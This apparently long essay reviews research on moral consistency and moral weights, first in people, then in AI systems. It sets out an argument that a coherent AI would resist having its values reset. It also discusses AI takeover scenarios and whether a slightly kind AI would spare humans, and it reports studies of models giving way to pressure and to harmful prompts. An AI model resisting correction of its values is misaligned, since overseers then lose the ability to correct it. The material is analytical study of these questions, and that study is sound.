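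If people don't favour Rokia to begin with, a lesson can't make them stop, so the replication also leaves the claim about levelling down unsupported. Hypothetical donations are a weaker test than real ones because people don't give up any money. But other researchers have also had trouble finding the effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, failed to reproduce a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals that focus on one victim and appeals that focus on many.

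*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports studies in which identifying a victim affected people's feelings but did not reliably increase how much they were willing to give. Apparently, a person can feel more for Rokia without giving her more weight against their own other aims, which is closer to what Hume described.

The original experiments therefore illustrate levelling down very well but give little reason to think it is common. To estimate how often it happens, we would need a gap in concern that large studies can reproduce when real money is at stake.

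### Pigs, dogs and lunch

Horne, Rottman and Lawrence (2021) tested a version of the friend's question about dogs and pigs in *Can coherence-based interventions change dogged moral beliefs about meat-eating?*, using "memes" that pointed out the moral similarities between the two animals. Earlier work had suggested that appeals to coherence could change people's beliefs about abstract principles. Beliefs about meat are a harder test, because a person who changes them may have to give up something she enjoys every day. Researchers also need to measure beliefs about eating both animals. A woman who reads the meme could decide that eating pigs is worse than she thought or that eating dogs is not so bad, and a question about pigs alone would detect only the first change.

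Even when people's beliefs change, their diets may not. *Interventions and Animal Consumption* tested lessons about animals used for food in a laboratory and then in college classes, comparing classes that covered animal ethics with classes that did not. Students in the animal ethics classes generally knew more about farm animals afterwards, and were less accepting of the usual justifications for eating meat and of the view that species matters in itself. But neither the laboratory lessons nor the classes measurably changed how much meat the students said they ate.

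In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Because students' reports of their own meals are not very reliable, the researchers used receipts to see what 495 of the students had bought at campus restaurants before and after the class.

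| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, after | 45% | 52% |

This is better evidence than a questionnaire that moral instruction can change the overall weight people give to animals, because people who buy a different lunch are putting animals' interests ahead of their own tastes at least some of the time. The effect was modest, since nearly half of these meals still contained meat. Most of the students who studied meat did not call factory-farmed meat unethical, so many of them had no conflict between belief and diet.

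The study doesn't show that consistency was responsible. The students were given an article and perhaps a video, and they talked with classmates for nearly an hour. Any of these could have affected them. Some may have compared pigs with dogs and found no relevant difference. Others may have been disgusted by what they saw, or may have noticed that people they liked were ordering meals without meat.

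Another approach is to answer the excuses people make. *Food for Thought* (2020) describes a dialogue designed to counter moral disengagement, the ways of thinking that let people do something without blaming themselves for it. In two studies, people who went through the dialogue evaluated meat differently afterwards and were less willing to eat it, apparently because they were less morally disengaged. In the example of the three beliefs about pork, the dialogue made it harder to resolve the inconsistency by finding a relevant difference. Being less willing to eat meat doesn't necessarily mean eating less of it, though, as the receipts and class surveys suggest.

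### One-thousandth of a child

Singer has also tested an argument about how much strangers count. In 2020 he and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer won a contest, organized by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, to write a philosophical argument that would persuade people to give to charity. Their entry concerned trachoma, an infection that can gradually make a child go blind. It ran roughly as follows:

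1. A donation of as little as $25 can prevent somebody from going blind.
2. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more, if they could afford it, to prevent their own child from going blind.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than one-thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child.
4. So it is good to give to organizations that treat trachoma.

The participants had a small chance of winning a $10 bonus and said how much of it they would donate. People who had read the winning argument offered about $4 on average, roughly 50% more than the average of about $2.60 among people who had read a text on another subject.

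Like the verdict on Fred, the argument sets a minimum weight but doesn't require equality. A mother can accept it and still count her daughter for several hundred times as much as a stranger's child. Hardly anybody denies that foreign children count at all, and the argument isn't meant to establish that. It starts from a sacrifice she would readily make for one child and concludes that she should make a much smaller one for another. So if it works because of its reasoning, it raises the weight of people who were already in the domain.

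The argument may persuade people for reasons other than its logic. The reader also has to imagine her own child going blind, and Hume would have expected that to move her more than the arithmetic. The argument won a contest with many entries, so luck probably contributed to its result. Giving away part of a bonus one may never receive is much easier than giving away wages. Researchers could separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the image by comparing the argument with a text that describes the blind child just as vividly but leaves out the fraction.

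### Measuring who counts and how much

Some surveys that seem to measure the size of people's moral circles also measure how much weight people give to those inside. *Moral Expansiveness* (2016), by Charlie Crimston and colleagues, introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in which people place each of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals and plants, in one of four zones. An entity scores 3 points in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so the total ranges from 0 to 90.

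The zones distinguish excluding an entity from giving it little concern, but the total score does not. Someone who puts 10 entities in the inner circle and leaves out the other 20 scores 30. Someone who puts all 30 on the fringes also scores 30, although she includes three times as many entities and gives each far less concern. If an argument moved her from the second pattern to the first, her total would not change.

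The scores are also only ranks, so they don't show whether somebody in the inner circle counts three times as much as somebody on the fringes, or how much a person would give up for either. To estimate how much people value one relative to the other, researchers have to make them choose between the two.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues ran two studies, with 622 participants in total, that asked children aged five to nine and adults whom they would save when different numbers of humans and animals were in danger. Almost all the adults would save one human before 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save 10 pigs before one human, although they valued pigs less than dogs.

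Most of those adults would presumably say that dogs matter, so a survey about inclusion would record them as agreeing with the children. That agreement leaves open how they would choose between dogs and humans. An adult who saves one human before 100 dogs is either treating the human's death as more than 100 times as bad as a dog's or refusing to weigh dogs against people. As with the human and the rabbit, the choice doesn't isolate the relative weight w, because she may think the human loses far more by dying. Asking people to trade equal amounts of pain would test w better, if they could be persuaded that the amounts were equal.

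People may not use any fixed weights. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK to choose between groups of patients. Common principles for rationing health care give priority to severe conditions when the groups are the same size, but also let enough very minor ailments outweigh one very serious illness. About 44% of participants did not always favour the more severely ill when the groups were the same size. Among those who did, most refused to let minor ailments add up without limit.

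The patient with the serious illness and the people with minor ailments are all moral patients, and someone could give them equal weight but still refuse to add up the minor ailments against the serious illness. Luptáková calls this a case-principle inconsistency because people's choices in particular cases depart from established principles. It need not be a mistake, since reflective equilibrium allows people to keep their judgments about the cases and give up the principle.

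### Does reasoning cause moral progress?

In *Let's Not Get Ahead of Ourselves* (2024), Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden argue that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They distinguish two kinds of evidence offered to show that it does. One is meant to show that reasoning is generally a powerful way to change moral beliefs, and the other that it explains particular improvements in history. Rehren and Blunden use a model of moral change by Campbell and Kumar to examine the assumptions behind both, and conclude that the available evidence doesn't support those assumptions.

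Victor Kumar and Joshua May are more optimistic. They think pessimists rely on weak experiments, misread good ones, and attack a caricature of reasoning. In their view, people reason when they apply a principle, compare cases for consistency, or treat the opinions of people they trust as evidence. They argue that such reasoning has helped change attitudes and behaviour on charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat, particularly among people who trust and respect each other.

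In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) describe two studies with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants were more likely to recognize inconsistencies in other people's judgments than in their own. They spent longer checking other people's answers, but that explained only a small part of the difference. Making people accountable for their judgments had no effect, though it might have if they had been making excuses for themselves. Luptakova and colleagues note that the result fits the idea that consistency reasoning works best between people, but they couldn't find out what caused the difference.

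This helps to explain how an argument could spread through a society. But people can notice an inconsistency without removing it, and removing it is not always progress, since a slave owner's defence of slavery could also be consistent. Kumar and May need evidence that people who encountered the arguments changed for the better, and changed more than they would have anyway through trade, self-interest or getting to know each other.

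The classroom study comes closest to supplying this, because it used students who studied charity as a comparison group to estimate what meat purchases would have been without the lessons on meat. But it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the rest of what happened in the classroom, and it covers lunches on a university campus. Rehren and Blunden can accept all its results and still say that we don't know what persuaded millions of people to change their minds about slavery. Historical cases have no control group, so Kumar and May would have to compare places where people encountered the same arguments at different times, and show that attitudes changed only after the arguments arrived.

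## Whether pressure toward coherence would act the same way on an AI

People who hear the argument about dogs and pigs often feel uncomfortable about being inconsistent, and this discomfort can change their minds. An AI system may have nothing like it, but other pressures could make its values more coherent. It may waste resources when its choices conflict, users may challenge it to reconcile two of its answers, and developers may reward it for answering consistently. These pressures could have different effects on whom the system cares about and how much.

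### Three pressures toward coherence

An AI that uses a lot of resources to help one stranger and then refuses to use a few to help another is being wasteful, just as a person would be. If it makes millions of such choices, it has a strong reason to settle on a single exchange rate. This pushes it toward expected-utility coherence, which means satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but those axioms allow any value of λ.

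A different pressure is to make the moral judgments an AI states agree with each other. Suppose a chatbot explains how to butcher a pig but refuses to explain how to butcher a dog, and a user asks what the difference is. If the chatbot can't name one, it could refuse both requests or grant both. Either response would bring the relative weights its answers imply for pigs and dogs closer together. This pressure would raise λ only if one of the judgments was about how much to give up, as the verdict on Fred was, and the AI acted on what it said.

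Developers can also reward a model for giving the same answer after they reword a question or reorder the options. A model that always saves the human would earn the full reward, and so would one that always saves the dog. This training could make unequal moral weights more stable instead of correcting them. It could also teach the model to answer consistently without changing how it spends a budget.

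| Pressure | Domain | Relative weight | Overall weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility coherence | Leaves it open | Keeps each weight the same from one choice to the next | Keeps λ the same, at any value |
| Agreement among moral judgments | Can widen or narrow it | Brings beings that seem alike closer together, by levelling up or down | Changes λ only through judgments about sacrifice |
| Rewards for consistent answers | Can entrench the current one | Can entrench unequal weights | May change only what the model says |

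### A settled weight and an unsettled one

Suppose an AI already has coherent preferences, with a λ of 0.01 and a relative weight of 1 for each human. It can give up 1 unit of its own good to bring humans 1,000 units. By its present values, the trade is a net gain of 0.01 × 1,000 − 1, or 9 units.

If the AI let someone reset its λ to zero, it would refuse such bargains and lose 9 units each time, by its current values. If it let someone reset λ to 1, it would accept these bargains but would also give up 500 units to bring humans 1,000, which its current values put at 10 − 500 = −490. It therefore has a reason to resist both changes, and the same reasoning that keeps its small concern for humans from disappearing also keeps it from growing. Someone could still correct its factual mistakes, for example about what hurts people, but that would change the u's and not λ.

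Other AIs might be able to eliminate a small λ through competition, even if the AI that had it wanted to keep it, but being slightly kind is a very small handicap. Suppose one AI reinvests everything it has, while another does the same except for diverting a trillionth of its investment to helping humans. By the time the first has grown a billionfold, the kinder AI will be smaller by about two parts in 100 billion. If it diverted a tenth instead, it would end up only about an eighth as large as its rival. Competition of this kind would therefore wear down a large λ much faster than a tiny one. An AI could also wait until the competition was over before helping humans, although they might not survive the wait.

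An AI whose drives still conflict has no settled λ to protect. Suppose a drive to build things has 99% of the influence over its decisions and a drive to keep humans alive has 1%. Sparing the Earth would give the kind drive everything it aims at and deprive the building drive of only a billionth of what it could otherwise have. What happens to the weak drive depends on how the AI reconciles the two:

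| Method of reconciling the drives | What happens to the kind drive |
|---|---|
| The stronger drive decides every question | It vanishes in practice, because the building drive favours taking the last billionth |
| The AI adds up the gains and losses, weighted by influence | It persists, because its gain counts for about ten million times the other drive's loss |
| Each drive gets resources in proportion to its influence | It persists, with ten million times what sparing the Earth requires |
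| Drives strengthen their allies and weaken their opponents | It may grow or vanish, as in the coherence shifts that psychologists describe in people |

An AI could end up with coherent preferences by any of these routes. A demand for coherence alone doesn't determine whether humans survive.

### A trillionth part of kindness

In the comments on Nate Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he and Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, debated how much a very weak concern for humans could achieve. Christiano did not dispute the title's claim, but he thought it was a mistake to be confident that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

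Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether weak agents who happen to exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to this. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Christiano found it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, because humans are the only intelligent species we have been able to observe.

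Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if many separate accidents each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own. AI developers also train their systems to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind. But he found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution stopped shaping us while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness is often a disadvantage in that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

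Christiano's argument also relied on minds being messy. The more separate and conflicting preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. How an AI reconciles its preferences therefore matters, because it might begin with a trace of kindness and discard it while making its values coherent.

Soares granted that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he expected those resources to go to something similar that the AI liked better. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could use the same $5 to help the fish develop until they understood friendship, which he would value more. An AI might likewise prefer beings that resembled humans but suited its tastes.

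Whether this would leave anything for actual humans depends on how readily the AI would substitute its improved version for them. Suppose it values each unit spent on humans at 1 and each unit spent on the improved version at 1.1. If these values stay the same however much it spends, the AI would spend its whole budget on the improved version, and a larger budget wouldn't help humans. If returns diminish, so that each doubling of spending on either group adds a fixed amount of value, the AI should divide the budget in the ratio 1 to 1.1, and humans would get about 48%.

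Soares also thought there were too many ways to satisfy a creature's preferences. An AI could grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or it could try to work out what they would want if they were wiser. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Christiano replied that an ordinary kind person who found that creatures hated the help they were offered would try something else. The AI could notice that humans objected to being killed without having a complete theory of what was good for them.

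Soares said the conversation had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with alien values would keep humans around and alter them to suit itself, though he wasn't sure how likely this was. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, since an AI could have many other reasons to kill them. He thought that nobody would have to die if the AI were one part in a billion kind. If it were only one part in a trillion kind, he thought it could matter whether people counted being stored and revived later as survival.

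### What reflection could do to kindness

In the discussion, Oliver Habryka doubted that kindness would keep its meaning as an AI thought harder about it. An AI might begin with something like concern for existing people and then ask why they should matter more than minds it could create. This consistency argument widens the set of beings who receive moral concern. Habryka expected that he too might stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

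Christiano suggested that this amounted to predicting that humans who reflected for long enough would want to replace existing creatures with better ones. Habryka rejected that summary. He compared the AI to people today, who do nothing for the gods and plant spirits their ancestors took seriously. That is because we no longer think the concept refers to anything to care about, not because we decided to be harsh. An AI could come to regard "existing", "weak" or "preference" as confused concepts too.

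The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people stopped making offerings to the gods when they stopped believing the gods existed, and an AI would presumably still believe that humans exist. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, thought it implausible that most people, on reflection, would want to end the lives of humans who wanted to keep living.

Another participant replied that a slightly kind AI would foresee the danger and avoid any process of reflection that would lead somewhere horrifying. Habryka answered that the process would seem fine to the AI and horrifying only to us. He gave the example of people who reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter, endorsing each step of a process he found deeply horrifying. In the terms used here, an AI could carefully preserve its λ while changing its mind about which beings belong in the brackets and what counts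 as benefiting them.

Farm animals raise a different problem. In a later discussion of the exchange, a commenter accepted that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but objected that they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report in *Speciesism in AI* that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals each year. People's concern for these animals isn't zero, but it hardly matters when G, the value of their other aims, includes the value they place on eating animal products.

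Christiano's original claim allowed for this, since he said we kill cows when doing so meaningfully helps us achieve something else. He was discussing an AI that would gain almost nothing by killing humans. So the objection counts against relying on a small λ if the AI would benefit from using people or expects them to get in its way. Kindness to the members of a species also doesn't always include wanting the species to continue. One reader of the post said he wished chickens well and would spend a large fraction of his resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

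A tiny concern for humans could also come with other tiny preferences. One commenter asked why an AI that inherited a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also inherit a similar amount of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that he had not been discussing spite, and that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflicted with what humans wanted.

### Sharing a small budget with more minds

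Suppose an AI devotes one millionth of its resources to others and divides this equally among 10 billion humans. Each person receives 10⁻¹⁶ of the AI's resources. Somebody then persuades the AI that there is no relevant difference between these people and 10¹⁶ other minds, perhaps digital ones. If the AI keeps the same budget and shares it equally among them all, each person receives about 10⁻²², a millionth of what they received before. Humanity's total share falls from a millionth to about a trillionth.

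Unlike the agent with 10 neighbours and 90 strangers, this AI can't level up when its domain grows, at least if caring means spending. Giving every mind what each human used to receive would take slightly more than everything it has. Widening its domain must therefore reduce what it spends on each human, even if it raises its overall weight as high as possible.

This may be less alarming than it would be if people's quality of life were proportional to their share, because survival may require only a fixed amount of resources, and any share that provides that amount is enough. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The table compares humanity's share with the fraction of its resources the AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, treating starlight as the AI's only resource.

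| What the AI controls | Humanity's share before dilution | Humanity's share after dilution |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | About 2,200 times the cost | About 1/450 of the cost |
| 100 billion similar stars | About 220 trillion times the cost | About 220 million times the cost |

If the AI controls only the Sun, diluting humanity's share could leave the Earth dark. If it controls a galaxy's worth of stars, even a diluted share is far more than enough, because humanity's needs stay the same while the AI's resources grow.

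Sparing the Earth might also delay an AI's expansion into space. A participant in the discussion estimated the delay at about a month, and Christiano thought this was roughly right. For an AI with no preference for getting things sooner, the participant put the loss within a few orders of magnitude of a trillionth of its resources. Humanity's diluted share is about that size, so dilution could still determine whether the AI spares the Earth. An impatient AI would have to be much kinder to accept the delay.

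The calculation also assumes that the AI gives every mind an equal share. If it put each unit of resources wherever that unit did the most good, it might give humans nothing, because digital minds could need fewer resources to keep happy. Needing few resources to survive protects humans only if the AI has some reason to save them in particular, or if helping the other minds has diminishing returns.

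### Coherent models that value lives unequally

These arguments concern AIs that could reshape the Earth, but researchers can already measure how language models trade one being's interests against another's. In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported the preferences of 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked the models which of two they preferred, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices.

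Larger models were more coherent by several measures. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes.

This coherence did not make the models impartial. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's, and a user could then point out that its choices contradict its stated principles.

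Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates by fitting a curve of the form U = a ln N + b to the value each model placed on N lives. On such a curve, saving a second life adds about 69 times as much value as saving a hundredth. A model's ranking can be perfectly coherent even if it gives each additional life less weight than the one before.

The results fit the view that expected-utility coherence does not determine the moral weights. But they come from comparing models that also differ in size and training data. Nobody made a single model more coherent and measured how its exchange rates changed.

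The study also bears on whether an AI would preserve a weak preference. The researchers asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their current preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike the reversal more when the preference was stronger. A settled AI would have reason to answer this way, but Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that the results don't show that current models actively resist changes. They retrained a model's preferences to resemble those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so developers can sometimes change the weights directly, without having to persuade the model.

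### Pigs, dogs and chimpanzees

The 2025 study by Jotautaitė and colleagues tested models on cases much closer to the dog lover's. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models refused about 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. For pigs, cows and chickens, they complied about 59% of the time, though Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected.

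In a larger test, 17 models from six companies read 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, they classified 86% as speciesist, meaning they discriminated against animals because of their species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. More capable models tended to be more coherent in the other study, but in this one they were not consistently more likely to condemn the statements.

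Seven models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3) also answered questions that psychologists had put to people. They nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than American adults had shown. But their answers changed when the question specified the mental capacities of a human and a chimpanzee who both needed the same medicine.

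| Who needs the medicine | American participants | The seven models |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a chimpanzee with equal capacities | Favoured the human | No preference |
| A human and a more capable chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |
| Two humans with different capacities | Slightly favoured the more capable one | Nearly all strongly favoured the more capable one |

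These models answered as we would expect of someone who accepted that only capacities matter and applied this rule to everyone. They showed greater concern for animals, but they also gave less capable humans lower priority. Most of the models thus resolved the Singer Problem, which Arneson could not solve, by ranking humans. The study can't show that they reasoned this way. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that mentioning capacities may have led the models to emphasize them, and that the models had probably encountered the psychological tests during training.

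### Do models have stable weights?

A consistency argument can change a model's moral weights only if the model has some. In June 2026, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues challenged the idea that models have a single set of weights in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked models to make the same kinds of choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

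The models' broad priorities stayed much the same across these tasks, but their exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. That would turn a rate of 10 lives for one into about 4 or 25 for one. Mazeika and colleagues had found that preferences stayed stable under changes in language, wording and unrelated text, but those changes don't give the model a different task. The later result suggests that a model can be coherent within each task without using the same exchange rate across tasks.

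Unless the tasks differed in a relevant way, an AI that helped strangers at one rate when writing news articles and at another when writing video scripts would be as incoherent as the woman who gave up 10 units on Monday and refused to give up 1 on Tuesday. Developers could train it to use the same rate everywhere, but they would have to choose which rate.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models act on the preferences they state. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first measured how each model ranked outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities and religions, or animals of various species. The rankings predicted about 94% of the models' further choices.

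Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
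| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Encouragement improved the models' work, so they could do better, but the chance to bring about an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a questionnaire don't show that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. In the formula's terms, researchers may have measured something like the relative weights while the λ that governs effort was close to zero. The models may also have given little credence to an imaginary sponsor, but the harmful outcomes were just as imaginary and still made the work worse.

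This gap resembles the one between Hume's man with the shilling and his opinion of the house. But effort is only one way of acting on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched both their advice about donations and the requests they refused.

### Changing a model's answers

Winning an argument with a chatbot may have little lasting effect, because a model's parameters usually stay the same during a conversation. Unless the system stores the exchange or its developers train on it, the argument won't affect the answers the next user gets. A chatbot's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument.

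In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), van Nuenen reported nearly 130,000 judgments from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The test retold everyday disputes in different ways without changing the underlying conflict. For example, telling the models that other people took a certain view could change whom they blamed. Their judgments were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, where people are also most likely to want an argument.

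*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (June 2026) tested nine models and found that they gave way to moral pressure about as readily when it pushed them towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. They were better at telling the difference on factual questions. GPT-4o did worse when it reasoned for longer. When a prompt invoked moral authority, its rate of harmful compliance was about 10% at baseline, 32% when it reasoned in a sentence or two, and 56% when its reasoning had no length limit. If a user persuades a model that pigs matter as much as dogs, the user might have persuaded it of the opposite just as easily.

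De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested the pressure from training more directly in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They trained a language model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared pairs of its own arguments and rewarded the ones it judged better. It became more decisive, and the order of the options affected its answers less. But it remained vulnerable to reframing and to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

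The training rewarded good arguments, which also increased consistency. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that developers can improve consistency under reordering without improving the moral judgment it is supposed to indicate. Their benchmarks measure the stability and quality of answers, not how much weight a model gives one moral patient relative to another. A model could therefore have passed the reordering test whether its concern for animals had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

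*Incoherent by Design* (August 2026) addresses the related question of whether a model that has adopted an ethical stance applies it coherently. As the paper points out, this is separate from the question of which stance to adopt. A model that consistently argued as an egoist would do well on coherence.

None of these results shows whether a consistency argument changes a model's weights. An experiment could test this in three steps:

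1. Measure how the model trades equal amounts of pain in dogs, pigs and humans, and how much of a budget it will spend to prevent that pain. Do this in several kinds of task.
2. Give one group of copies the argument that dogs and pigs are alike. Give a second group an equally polished argument that they differ, and a third group a bare statement that experts think they are alike.
3. Repeat the measurements in new tasks that don't mention the argument, with the argument still available to the model. For example, ask it to order lunch for a conference at which the meal without pork costs more.

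If the copies followed both arguments equally well, the experiment would have measured compliance. If only the argument for similarity worked, and it moved dogs and pigs closer together without changing the lunch order, it would have changed their relative weights with no visible effect on λ. The researchers would also have to check whether pigs had moved up or dogs had moved down.
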